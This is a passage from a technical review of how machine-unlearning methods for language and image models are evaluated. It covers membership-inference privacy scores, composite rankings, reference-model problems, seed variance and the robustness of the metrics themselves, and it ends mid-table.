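A more direct test is whether an attacker could tell that the forgotten texts were once in the training data. Researchers call this attack *membership inference*, and it works because a model usually predicts its training texts better than new ones. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a diagnostic model from which a patient's records have been removed. An attacker who can detect that the records were there may learn that the patient has the disease.

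The benchmark includes BBC news articles published after August 2023, randomly divided into a forget set, a retain set and a holdout set that the model never sees. The attack, Min-K% Prob, rates how familiar a text is to the model from its least probable tokens. Let A be the probability that a random forget-set article looks *less* familiar than a random holdout article. (A is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, a common measure of how well a test separates two groups.) A value of 0.5 means that the attack cannot separate the two sets. If the model still remembers the articles, A is close to 0. If the edit has made them look stranger than unseen articles, A is close to 1. The score is

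PrivLeak = 100 × (A_edited − A_reference)/A_reference.

If the reference model has an A of 0.48, an edited model with an A of 0.24 scores −50, and one with an A of 0.96 scores +100. Both are failures, since the ideal score is 0. The forget and holdout texts may differ for reasons unrelated to training, so Lee and colleagues compare with the reference model's A instead of assuming 0.5.

Dividing by the reference value makes the scale lopsided. The lowest possible score is −100, but the highest is above 100 whenever the reference value is below 0.5. On news articles, *GROM* (2026) reports scores above 100 for NPO and GradDiff and −3.80 for its own method. Averaging scores across several edits also requires taking absolute values first, because otherwise a model at +60 and another at −60 would average to a perfect 0.

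Only one of the eight methods that Lee and colleagues tested on 7-billion-parameter models avoided severe leakage. *EvoMU* (2026) cautions that the attack is sensitive to how the texts are split and that its results can vary a lot between random samples, so small differences near 0 are weak grounds for ranking methods. A score near 0 shows only that this attack failed. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* could still detect unlearned texts with very high confidence using a stronger audit.

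### Four attacks in one score

Dorna and colleagues use four membership-inference attacks in OpenUnlearning, including Min-K% Prob. For each attack, they give the edited model a score from 0 to 1 for how closely its result matches the reference model's. The privacy score is the harmonic mean of the four. TOFU had no holdout set, so they generated new fictional authors with the original prompts. Some of their results for a model with 1 billion parameters were:

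| Model | Forgetting | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 |
| Reference | 0.31 | 1.00 |

The reference model's forgetting score is only 0.31, because even a model that never saw an author can predict many of the ordinary words in an answer. IdkNLL removed too little. GradDiff scored far higher on forgetting than the reference model, but its privacy score is lower than the unedited model's, so its rank depends heavily on whether the ranking includes privacy.

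The overall score is the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility, but the first two use conflicting standards. The forgetting score keeps rising when a model goes beyond the reference model, while the privacy score falls when the model differs from it. As a result, the reference model gets only 0.58 overall. A model with 0.60 for forgetting, 0.80 for privacy and 1 for utility would get 0.77 and outrank the model it should imitate. Scoring forgetting by distance from the reference model's score of 0.31 would remove the conflict.

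### Evaluation without a reference model

In practice, the reference model that all these measures need rarely exists. Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* that a developer who had one could use it and would not need unlearning. TOFU avoids the problem by teaching the model about its fictional authors in a short round of fine-tuning. Repeating that round without some of the authors takes little compute, whereas repeating the original training of a large model takes far more. Dorna and colleagues left their privacy score out of tuning because developers usually lack both a reference model and a matching holdout set.

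DCUE, an alternative from Miao and colleagues, is for developers who have fine-tuned an open model on private data. The original open model was not trained on that data, so it can partly replace the reference model. However, it also lacks everything the edited model learned from the retain set. DCUE tries to measure this difference and subtract it.

A language model first picks out the core tokens of each answer, the few words that carry the fact. The evaluator records the probabilities that the edited and original models give to these tokens, and finds the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. The evaluator does this once for the forget set and once for a validation set of similar questions that neither model saw in training. The corrected gap is

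D_corrected = D_forget − min(D_validation, D_forget),

and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test converts it into a p-value. For example, a forget-set gap of 0.45 and a validation gap of 0.30 give a corrected gap of 0.15.

Miao and colleagues checked the correction with 100 random validation sets. The p-values closely matched those from a real reference model, with one outlier in 200 trials on Phi-1.5 and none on Llama 2. But they checked only unedited and fully retrained models, and most real edits fall between these extremes or beyond them.

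The correction can also hide over-erasure, because the gaps show only the size of a difference, not its direction. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probabilities on unseen questions, giving a validation gap of 0.30, and the edit pushes the forget-set probabilities below the original model's, giving a gap of 0.25. The corrected gap is 0, which is a perfect result. But if fine-tuning would have raised the forget-set probabilities by a similar amount, the edited model's true gap from a reference model would be at least 0.30.

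DCUE also has the difficulties of p-values. In the test with the largest forget set, the unedited Llama 2 model scored 3.9 × 10⁻⁵¹, and SimNPO, the best of six methods, scored 2.7 × 10⁻⁴². SimNPO's score is almost 700 million times higher, but by the formula above, its corrected gap is only about 9% smaller.

### Variation between reference models

Even retraining a model without the material does not give a single probability to compare against. In the example about the author's father, the three reference models gave "a professional videographer" probabilities of 30%, 6% and 0.2%. An edited model that gives it 1% is therefore within the range of models that never learned the answer.

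*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* deals with this by first measuring how much reference models differ from each other. Its measure, FADE, compares whole distributions of outputs instead of a few fixed answers. If p is the edited model's probability for an output x and r the reference model's, then

FADE = average of log(r/p) over the reference model's outputs + average of log(p/r) over the edited model's outputs.

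Identical models score 0. For images, FADE uses an approximation based on how well each model removes noise. The results for Van Gogh's style in a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 were:

| Model compared with the reference | Unlearning accuracy | FADE |
|---|---|---|
| Another reference model | 0.99 | 1.9 |
| Unedited | 0.00 | 108.2 |
| ESD | 1.00 | 209.4 |
| SalUn | 0.26 | 216.9 |
| EDiff | 0.98 | 327.8 |

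All three edits moved the model further from the reference, including two with almost perfect unlearning accuracy. This is strong evidence that the edited models do not behave like models that never learned the material, but it does not show that the edits are useless. FADE has no upper limit and heavily penalises any output from one model that the other would almost never produce, even a harmless one such as a refusal or a plain picture. The reference models may also have learned some of the material. If they too started from Stable Diffusion 1.5, they were not trained on the benchmark's Van Gogh images but had probably been trained on others.

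### What should remain

*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* accepts the reference model as the goal but argues that most methods instead train the model to refuse, to spread its probability evenly over the possible answers, or to suppress certain answers. Each behavior is correct only if the reference model does the same. These methods fail most clearly when both the forget set and the retain set support the same answer.

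Suppose a company must remove an employee's file, which says that she lives in Trieste, but a news article in the retain set says so too. A reference model might answer "Trieste" with a probability of 0.60. If an edit limits that answer to 0.05, the edited model differs from the reference model by at least 0.55. In general, if the reference model gives a set of answers a total probability of ρ and the edit allows at most α, then

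distance ≥ ρ − α,

where the distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of answers. Suppressing only the exact wording in the file would avoid this, but paraphrases would still reveal what it says.

The paper's own method, EASE, trains two small assistant models. The first captures what the main model learned from the forget set and from similar retained examples, and the second captures only the similar retained examples. As the main model generates text, EASE subtracts the first assistant's influence from the main model's token scores and adds back the second's. EASE had the best combined score in five of six TOFU settings. It doesn't change the main model's weights, so anyone who has them can skip the correction, just as they could skip an output filter.

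### When the aim is ignorance

For dangerous knowledge, resembling a reference model may be the wrong goal. A model trained without a set of papers on pathogens could still work out some of their content from textbooks, and a developer would not accept an unlearned model that could do the same. *TULIP* (2026) compares truth ratios with a reference model's on TOFU, but on WMDP it aims for 25% accuracy, the level expected from guessing.

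*KUDA* (2026) uses a fixed target even on TOFU, counting forgetting as successful when the truth ratio is close to 1. This requires no reference model, but someone who has never heard of an author can still guess some facts from the author's name or the wording of the question. A truth ratio of exactly 1 on such questions would therefore indicate over-erasure.

For image models, matching a reference model and removing a concept can be very different goals. Stable Diffusion 2.1, like version 2.0, was trained on data filtered to exclude explicit images, so it is a rough reference model for nudity. On the I2P prompts, with a NudeNet threshold of 0.6, Lu and colleagues found 743 exposed body parts in images from version 1.4 and 586 in images from version 2.1, a 21% fall that they call minor. These counts include armpits, bellies and feet, which a filter for explicit images is unlikely to target.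 Without them, the count falls from 362 to 262, or 28%.

Version 2.1 is an imperfect reference. Some of its 586 detections may come from explicit images that its filter missed, or from its text encoder, which differs from version 1.4's. A model could also learn to draw bare skin from beach photographs and paintings that pass the filter. After erasure with MACE, version 1.4 produced only 111 detections. If version 2.1 is the standard, MACE removed far too much, but a developer who wants no nudity at all would still prefer 111 detections to 586.

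## How the choice of score changes which method wins

Dorna and colleagues ranked the same eight edited models twice, with and without a privacy score, and the method that came last in one ranking came first in the other. The winner can also change with smaller choices, such as which tuned version represents each method, how many random seeds the evaluator tries, and whether test questions mix retained and forgotten material.

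### With and without privacy

All eight models started from Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with 1 billion parameters, after training on TOFU's fictional authors. For the main ranking, Dorna and colleagues followed the procedure of a 2025 unlearning contest and took the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility. An appendix repeats the ranking with forgetting and utility only. The last column below is a recalculation from the published scores:

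| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean of all three | Harmonic mean without privacy | Arithmetic mean of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
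| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 | 0.59 |

When privacy is left out of the score, GradDiff rises from last to first and SimNPO falls from first to sixth. The rank correlation between the orders with and without privacy is about −0.6, where 1 would mean identical orders and −1 exactly opposite ones.

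GradDiff's low place in the main ranking comes entirely from its privacy score. A harmonic mean of three scores cannot exceed three times the lowest one, so a privacy score of 0.003 limits GradDiff to about 0.01, whatever its other two scores are. With an arithmetic mean, one low score can take away at most a third of the maximum possible score. Ranking by the arithmetic mean keeps SimNPO in first place but moves GradDiff up to second.

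Equal weights also matter more than they seem to. If the weight on privacy varies and forgetting and utility share the rest equally, the weighted harmonic mean has four different winners:

| Weight on privacy | Winner |
|---|---|
| below about 0.06% | GradDiff |
| 0.06% to 4% | AltPO |
| 4% to 30% | RMU |
| above 30% | SimNPO |

Equal weighting gives privacy a weight of 33%, just above the point where SimNPO overtakes RMU. SimNPO's lead there is only about 0.005, calculated from rounded scores. The reversal between SimNPO and GradDiff is much less sensitive to the weighting, because SimNPO leads at any privacy weight above 0.3%.

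A more basic problem with the ranking without privacy is that it places the retrained reference model, which never learned the material, below six of the eight methods. The model scores 0.31 for forgetting and 0.99 for utility, which gives a harmonic mean of 0.47. The appendix instead prints 0.58, the model's score with privacy included, so the model appears to beat RMU and SimNPO when it should rank below both. Ranking GradDiff far above the reference model rewards suppression of the material. That may suit a developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge, but TOFU simulates a request to delete personal data.

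### Which tuned model represents a method

Each row of the table shows one model chosen from many tuning trials. Each method nominally had 27 trials, but the settings that Dorna and colleagues list make only 20 combinations for GradDiff and IdkNLL and 24 for SimNPO. They chose the trial with the highest harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, without considering privacy.

The main ranking therefore judges methods on something their tuning ignored. Suppose one of GradDiff's other trials had produced a milder model, with 0.40 for forgetting, 0.55 for privacy and 0.95 for utility. These numbers are invented, but they show what the selection rule can do:

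| GradDiff model | Selection score (without privacy) | Final score (with privacy) |
|---|---|---|
| The selected one | 0.87 | 0.009 |
| The invented milder one | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The rule would discard the milder model, even though that model would have won the main ranking. Dorna and colleagues warn that model selection can change the rankings significantly, but they give no figures for other rules. GradDiff's last place shows that the settings that make it forget most leak badly, but it doesn't show how well a milder setting would do.

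Chen, He and colleagues (2026) faced the same choice in *Open-MMUnlearning* with language models that also read images. They tested ten methods on a privacy benchmark with questions about people in pictures. For each method, they selected the model with the highest arithmetic mean of forgetting and utility. They computed both on the same questions they used for the final results, and warn that the published scores may therefore be optimistic.

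Picking the best setting also inflates some methods' scores more than others, because Chen and colleagues tried 27 settings for some methods and only 3 for others. If all settings of a method were equally good, and chance alone moved the selection score with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of 27 settings would look about 0.020 better than average and the best of 3 about 0.008 better. Forgetting and utility make up two thirds of the final score, so the method with more settings would gain an advantage of about 0.008 in that score, compared with a gap of 0.007 between first and third place in the final ranking.

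That final ranking uses the arithmetic mean of forgetting, utility and robustness (resistance to attempts to recover the forgotten material). The harmonic means below are a recalculation:

| Model | Forgetting | Utility | Robustness | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.760 | 0.647 | 0.589 |
| MIP-Editor | 0.717 | 0.451 | 0.773 | 0.647 | 0.612 |
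| UNDIAL | 0.722 | 0.454 | 0.745 | 0.640 | 0.609 |
| Retrained reference | 0.696 | 0.444 | 0.776 | 0.638 | 0.603 |
| Unedited | 0.687 | 0.421 | 0.759 | 0.622 | 0.583 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.774 | 0.066 | 0.881 | 0.574 | 0.171 |

GradDiff ties for first place with MIP-Editor, which edits only the paths through the network that carry the target. On the harmonic mean, GradDiff drops to fifth of the ten methods, behind two that the table omits. Gradient ascent damaged the model so badly that it scored zero on six of seven general benchmarks. Yet the method has the highest robustness of all ten, because an attacker cannot extract facts from a model that no longer answers anything. Chen and colleagues point this out and advise reading the overall ranking together with its parts.

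Scores in the forgetting column are nearly the same whether a model learned the material or never did, and no choice of mean can fix this. The unedited model scores 0.687 and the retrained reference 0.696, a difference of only 0.009. GradDiff scores 0.085 above the reference, about nine times that difference.

### Random seeds

Two runs of the same method with the same settings can also give different results. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues distinguish two sources of randomness in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning* (2025). The *training seed* fixes the random choices made while training the unedited model, and the *unlearning seed* fixes those made during the edit. Researchers commonly repeat the edit several times from a single unedited model.

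If an evaluator trains I models and edits each of them J times, the variance of the average score is

(1/I) · (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn/J),

where σ²_train is the variance that comes from the starting model and σ²_unlearn the variance that comes from the edit. More edits per model shrink only the second term. With a single starting model, the variance can never fall below σ²_train.

Lanyon and colleagues measured how much the training seed and the unlearning seed each affect results on small image classifiers, using 75 training seeds and ten unlearning seeds per training seed. For UNSIR, a method that damages the forgotten class with specially designed noise and then repairs the rest, the variance of accuracy on the forgotten class averaged 38.6 across training seeds and 22.9 across unlearning seeds. With these variances, editing one model ten times gives an average accuracy with a standard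 error of 6.4 percentage points. Editing ten models once each lowers the standard error to 2.5 points but requires training nine more models. For UNSIR, a 95% interval two points wide would require 184 training seeds on average.

How much the results vary depends on the method. Random Labels, which retrains the model with wrong labels for the forgotten class, almost always reached the same accuracy when the target was a whole class. When the target was only part of a class, its results varied more between edits than between starting models. Small changes in code can also affect the variation. Lanyon and colleagues corrected an error in the published version of SSD (selective synaptic dampening), which shrinks the weights that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set. The variance of its accuracy on a whole forgotten class then rose from 0.1 to 455 (a standard deviation of 21 points).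 They did not retune the corrected version, so it might be steadier with other settings.

For language models, Lanyon and colleagues ran a smaller test on TOFU with five training seeds, again using Llama 3.2 1B. After gradient ascent, model utility and forget quality varied across seeds over nearly their full possible range. Part of this variation arises because forget quality is a p-value, and a few answers can change it greatly when the test has only 40 forget-set questions, as it did here.

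The study measures how much scores vary, but not how often the methods change order. If the same starting models are difficult for every method, the order could be steadier than the scores. Still, a lead as small as SimNPO's 0.005 over RMU isn't reliable without repeated runs, and Dorna and colleagues give only one score per method. Repeating the training is practical for TOFU, where one model takes about ten minutes, but not for Stable Diffusion, so rankings of image methods mostly describe how well they edit a few particular models. These rankings are enough for a developer who wants to edit one of those models, but they are weaker evidence about which method is better in general.

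### Questions that mix forgotten and retained material

Most benchmarks test the target and retained knowledge in separate questions. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built the BLUR benchmark to test prompts that contain both. In one test, they replaced one wrong option in multiple-choice questions from MMLU with a term that is frequent in the forget set. The options for an abstract algebra question might then be 0, 4, 6 and "Mpro", which is an enzyme found in coronaviruses and so plainly wrong.

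The models were versions of Zephyr-7B after the removal of hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security. Their accuracy, in percent, was:

| Method | Original questions | With an inserted term |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 61.0 | 49.7 |
| SCRUB | 59.6 | 60.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 57.8 | 58.5 |
| NPO with a penalty for changing retained answers | 57.6 | 59.5 |
| NPO | 57.5 | 56.8 |

RMU falls from first to last. A single forget-set term in a wrong option seems enough to disrupt the edited model's activations. SCRUB, which trains the model to imitate the unedited one on the retain set and depart from it on the forget set, keeps its accuracy. Hu and colleagues suggest that some methods even gain accuracy because they make the inserted terms improbable, which helps the model rule out a wrong answer.

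Another test joins a forget-set question and a retained question in one prompt. The score is the overlap (ROUGE-L recall) between the edited model's answer and the unedited model's answer to the retained question alone. On questions about Harry Potter and other fiction, the five methods scored 0.26 to 0.31 when the retained question stood alone and 0.10 to 0.15 when it followed a Harry Potter question. On TOFU, gradient ascent rose from last place to third when the questions were joined. Its score barely fell (0.32 to 0.31) because it was already low, while the scores of the other four methods each fell by about 0.2.

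These drops probably overstate the damage. Hu and colleagues do not report the unedited model's overlap on the joined questions, which would be below 1. In their example, unedited Zephyr-7B states Euler's theorem differently when the prompt also contains a question about norovirus. Without that baseline, the joined questions can rank the methods but cannot measure how much retention the edits destroyed. The test with inserted terms does not have this problem, because each question has one right answer.

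The right response to material with both benign and harmful uses is also not always clear. Hu and colleagues mention the question of whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is a common medicine, but its active ingredient is a toxin that could serve as a weapon. A cautious edit will be penalised if the evaluator puts this question in the retain set and rewarded if it is in the forget set.

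BLUR also tests *relearning* by training the edited model further on harmless text and checking whether the forgotten answers return. On the Harry Potter questions, SCRUB had the lowest overlap with the original answers, at 0.18, compared with 0.28 for NPO and 0.29 for gradient ascent. After further training on 20 paragraphs of lorem ipsum filler text, SCRUB had the highest, at 0.30, while the other two barely changed. The filler text contains nothing about Harry Potter, so SCRUB's advantage was fragile. However, its answers had been much less fluent than those of the other two methods, and further training may have restored ordinary phrasing more than facts.

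### Image methods: six aspects and one leaderboard

*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* avoids a composite score altogether. It compares seven methods on 33 concepts (characters and logos, art styles, celebrities and unsafe content) and reports six aspects separately:

- faithfulness: how often the target still appears, and how good the images look;
- alignment: whether images match ordinary captions, and whether the rest of a prompt still appears when the target does not;
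- pinpoint-ness: whether the model still draws the 100 dictionary words closest to the target according to CLIP;
- multilingual robustness: how often the target appears for prompts in Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese;
- attack robustness: how often it appears for 1,000 optimised prompts per concept;
- efficiency: computing time, memory and storage.

No method leads on all six aspects. This is a weak result, because if the six rankings were random and unrelated, the chance that one of the seven methods led them all would be only 1 in 16,807. But it does mean that any overall winner depends on weights, and even a plain average assigns them. The six aspects comprise 15 tasks, five of them translations. Averaging the tasks gives multilingual robustness a third of the weight and pinpoint-ness a fifteenth, while averaging the aspects gives each a sixth.

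The *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard*, which presents results from the eval-learn software for twelve techniques on Stable Diffusion, does choose weights and shows two versions of the result. With S for safety and Q for quality,

BenchScore = α·S + (1 − α)·Q,

where α is 0.6 in the safety-weighted version and 0.4 in the quality-weighted one. The table is sorted by the average of the two, which is the same as setting α to 0.5. S and Q do not appear in the table, but anyone can recover them from the two versions by solving a pair of equations. For six of the techniques:

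| Technique | Safety-weighted | Quality-weighted | Average | S (recovered) | Q (recovered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.824 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| MACE | 0.796 | 0.812 | 0.804 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| UCE | 0.738 | 0.781 | 0.759 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| SAFREE | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.719 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| ESD | 0.647 | 0.543 | 0.595 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| TraSCE | 0.576 | 0.400 | 0.488 | 0.93 | 0.05 |

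SSD wins the safety-weighted version and the average, and MACE wins the quality-weighted version. The lead passes from MACE to SSD when α, the weight on safety, is about 0.48, which falls between the two published weights. SAFREE would win if α were below 0.29, and TraSCE would win if it were above 0.94. Both intervene while the model generates an image and don't change its parameters.

Still other methods lead on the separate measurements. AdvUnlearn has the best FID, UCE the best CLIP score and SAFREE the best score on TIFA, which uses questions to check whether an image contains what the prompt describes. Four methods, including SSD, reduced the attack success rate on the I2P prompts to zero.

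SSD and MACE are tied at the top of the leaderboard, since the gap of 0.004 between them is too small to mean anything. The attack success rates on one set of adversarial prompts, MMA-Diffusion, are 0, 0.08, 0.17, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.50. These are all twelfths, which suggests that the test used about 12 images. With so few, one image would change a method's rate by about 8 points. The FIDs also suggest a small test, since small sets of images inflate FID. MACE's is 133 here, whereas Lu and colleagues measured 13.42 with 30,000 captions after using it to erase nudity. The leaderboard is still useful for comparing methods with very different profiles, such as SAFREE and TraSCE.

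### Comparing at equal retention

One way to avoid an exchange rate between erasure and retention is to make every method retain the same amount and then compare how much each has erased. Wang, Han and colleagues proposed this for language models in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2025). They weaken an edit by mixing the weights of the edited model with those of the unedited one:

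mixed weights = (1 − λ) · unedited weights + λ · edited weights.

The parameter λ sets the mix between the unedited model (λ = 0) and the fully edited one (λ = 1). The evaluator lowers λ until retention is back at an agreed level, such as 95% of its original value, and measures forgetting there. A method can then no longer win by sacrificing everything else, as an aggressive method like GradDiff could, or by changing nothing. Mixing also takes little computation because it requires no further training.

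Dorna and colleagues object that Wang, Han and colleagues measured both forgetting and retention with extraction strength alone. Extraction strength does not measure privacy, so it does not penalise over-erasure. The comparison also had no test of whether the model still writes fluently about the target.

Methods with equal retention on one test may also differ on another. RMU and SCRUB were within 1.4 points of each other on the original MMLU questions, close enough that an evaluator could reasonably have called them equal, but more than 10 points apart when one term was inserted into each question. Mixing also cannot strengthen an edit that already retains more than the agreed level, and it does not work for techniques such as SAFREE that do not edit weights.

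### Trade-off curves and the area under them

An evaluator can avoid choosing a single level of retention by testing each method at many strengths and plotting R against E. Researchers already run tuning trials that supply the points. The MACE variants trained for different numbers of steps, on which the harmonic and arithmetic means disagreed, form such a curve.

If one method has higher erasure at every level of retention, it wins under any formula that rewards both. The same reasoning applies to single models. In the results of Dorna and colleagues, SimNPO scores higher than UNDIAL and IdkNLL on forgetting, privacy and utility, so neither can rank above it under any choice of weights. The scores alone don't determine whether SimNPO or GradDiff ranks higher.

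Often the curves cross. Here are two invented methods, each tested at five strengths, with the erasure score that each reaches at a given level of retention:

| Retention score | Erasure, method A | Erasure, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

A is better for someone who needs at least 90% retention, and B for someone who can accept 80%. Comparing the methods at equal retention could favor either one, depending on the level chosen. Both methods have a best harmonic mean of 0.82, so reporting only that score would hide the difference.

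The area under the curve summarizes the plot as one number. It is the average, over all retention levels from 0 to 1, of the highest erasure score among the method's models that retain at least that much. If a method has only one model, the area is E × R, so this score extends the product formula to many models. In the example, the area is 0.75 for A and 0.84 for B.

But B's advantage comes from models that have lost more than a fifth of their retention score, which few developers would release. If the evaluator averages only over retention levels of 0.80 and above, A wins by 0.55 to 0.40. The choice of cut-off can also decide the winner, but readers can see and dispute a cut-off more easily than an exchange rate between removal and retention hidden in a formula.

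The area also depends on how many strengths the evaluator tries. An extra trial can raise it but never lower it, so a method with 27 settings has an advantage over one with 3, as in the comparison by Chen and colleagues. Giving every method the same number of trials removes only part of this advantage, because some methods have more settings to tune, and a grid that suits one method may miss the useful range of another. In the same comparison, even the best of nine settings for SMFA, a method designed to protect unrelated knowledge, scored zero on six of the seven general benchmarks. A curve drawn from those nine models would reflect the choice of settings as much as the method.

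## Testing the scores themselves

All of these rankings assume that the metrics measure what a model has lost. Researchers cannot confirm this from an edited model, because nobody knows for certain what it still contains. For text, they have therefore tested metrics on models whose training data they controlled, and have attacked edited models to see whether the measurements hold. Image metrics have received much less scrutiny.

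### Thirty models that know and thirty that do not

Dorna and colleagues trained 60 versions of Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU data. Thirty learned the facts about the 20 authors in the forget set, and thirty did not. Each model in the first group learned the facts from the original questions and answers, from reworded answers or from Wikipedia-style biographies. Each model in the second group was trained on the retain set alone, on the retain set plus wrong answers to the forget-set questions, or on the retain set plus biographies of real celebrities. Each group combines its three kinds of training data with five learning rates and two training lengths (3 × 5 × 2 = 30). A metric that only reacts to familiar wording will tend to score too high on the models trained on wrong answers and too low on those that learned the facts from biographies.

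*Faithfulness* measures how well the metric separates the two groups. Like PrivLeak, it uses the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen model that knows the facts scores higher than a randomly chosen one that does not. The two groups form 900 pairs, so ROUGE's AUC of 0.79 means it puts about 190 pairs in the wrong order.

*Robustness* is stability when somebody alters an edited model. Dorna and colleagues drew on about 400 models edited with eight methods, and discarded those that had lost more than 20% of their utility or that the metric did not classify as having forgotten. They then made two kinds of change. One is 4-bit compression (quantization), which rounds every weight to one of 16 values. Rounding teaches the model nothing, but it can cancel the small weight changes that hid a fact. The other is one round of retraining on the forget set. A model that has really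 forgotten should relearn the material no faster than the retrained reference model learns it for the first time. If m is the metric's value, with higher values for more knowledge, then

Q = min(m before compression / m after compression, 1),

R = min(gain of the reference model / gain of the edited model, 1),

where the gain is the rise in m during retraining. (The paper's text swaps the labels "before" and "after", which would make Q penalise the wrong change.) Suppose retraining raises a metric from 0.10 to 0.70 in an edited model and from 0.10 to 0.40 in the reference model. R is then 0.30/0.60 = 0.5. Robustness is the harmonic mean of Q and R, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness.

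The last column below is a recalculation:

| Metric | Faithfulness | Q | R | Overall | Overall, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| ROUGE, reworded answer | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
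| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Membership inference, ZLib | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| ROUGE after a jailbreak prompt | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Membership inference, Min-K | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Membership inference, LOSS | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Membership inference, Min-K++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

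Extraction strength ranks first because it has no serious weakness. The truth ratio is defined here as the correct answer's share of the combined probability of a correct and a wrong answer. It separates the groups best, but during retraining it rises much faster in edited models than in the reference model. The membership-inference metrics are mostly faithful but fragile, especially under compression.

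Like an uncorrected multiple-choice accuracy, the overall score gives credit for chance performance. Dorna and colleagues chose the harmonic mean partly to penalise a metric that always returns the same value, which would be stable but useless. Such a metric would have an AUC of 0.5 and a robustness of 1, so it would still score 0.67 overall, the same as Min-K and higher than two other metrics. Replacing the AUC with 2 × AUC − 1 lowers its overall score to 0. Extraction strength still ranks first after this change, but the metric based on the probability of a reworded answer drops from joint third to joint last.

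Small differences in faithfulness mean little, because with 30 models in each group, an AUC of 0.92 has a standard error of nearly 0.04. The models within each group are also closely related, so the 60 models provide less evidence than 60 independent ones would.

A low robustness score also doesn't prove that the metric was wrong. If compression restores a model's ability to recite an answer, ROUGE should rise. The earlier, lower score accurately described what the model wrote but was a poor guide to what someone could extract from it. Robustness therefore matters most to developers who plan to release the weights, and less to those who offer the model only through an interface and never compress or retrain it.

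Dorna and colleagues built their forgetting score from four of these metrics: extraction strength, exact memorization, truth ratio and the probability of a reworded answer. Their privacy score relies on the membership-inference metrics, which are the least robust group.

### Copying internal states between models

A model can retain a fact that no longer appears in its answers. To find such facts, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, look inside the network. *Activation patching* means copying the internal state of one model at a given layer into another model while both process the same text. Here the unedited model always receives the copy, and its remaining layers finish the computation. If the correct answer becomes less probable, the copied state lacked something that the unedited model needed. Their Unlearning Depth Score is calculated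 as follows for each question:

1. Copy the reference model's state into the unedited model at layer l, and record how far the log-probability of the answer drops. Call this Aₗ.
2. Do the same with the edited model's state, and call the drop Bₗ.
3. Ignore layers where Aₗ is 0.05 or less, because the reference model's ignorance hardly shows there.
4. Divide Bₗ by Aₗ in each remaining layer, with results outside the range from 0 to 1 moved to the nearer end.
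5. Average these ratios, weighting each layer by Aₗ.

Only the words that state the fact count toward the score, such as "Seoul, South Korea" in a sentence about somebody's birthplace. Suppose two layers have A values of 0.4 and 1.6 and B values of 0.1 and 0.8. The ratios B/A are 0.25 and 0.50, and the score is their average weighted by A, (0.4 × 0.25 + 1.6 × 0.50)/2.0 = 0.45. A score of 0 means the fact is intact, and 1 means as little of it remains as in the reference model. As a check, Lee, Kim and Jo scored 1-billion-parameter models that had never seen 10% or 50% of the forget set, and got 0.15 and 0.50 respectively.

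They then repeated the test by Dorna and colleagues with 20 metrics and 150 edited models, but changed the robustness formulas. The old Q penalises only a rise. Compression can make a model write worse, so its ROUGE score may drop for reasons unrelated to knowledge, and the old formula gives such a drop full marks. With m′ for the value after compression, the new formulas are

Q = 1 − |m′ − m| / (|m′| + |m|),

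R = 1 − |gain of edited − gain of reference| / (|gain of edited| + |gain of reference|).

A metric that doubles and a metric that halves now both get a Q of 0.67, where they used to get 0.5 and 1. Some of the results were:

| Metric | Faithfulness | Q | R | Overall |
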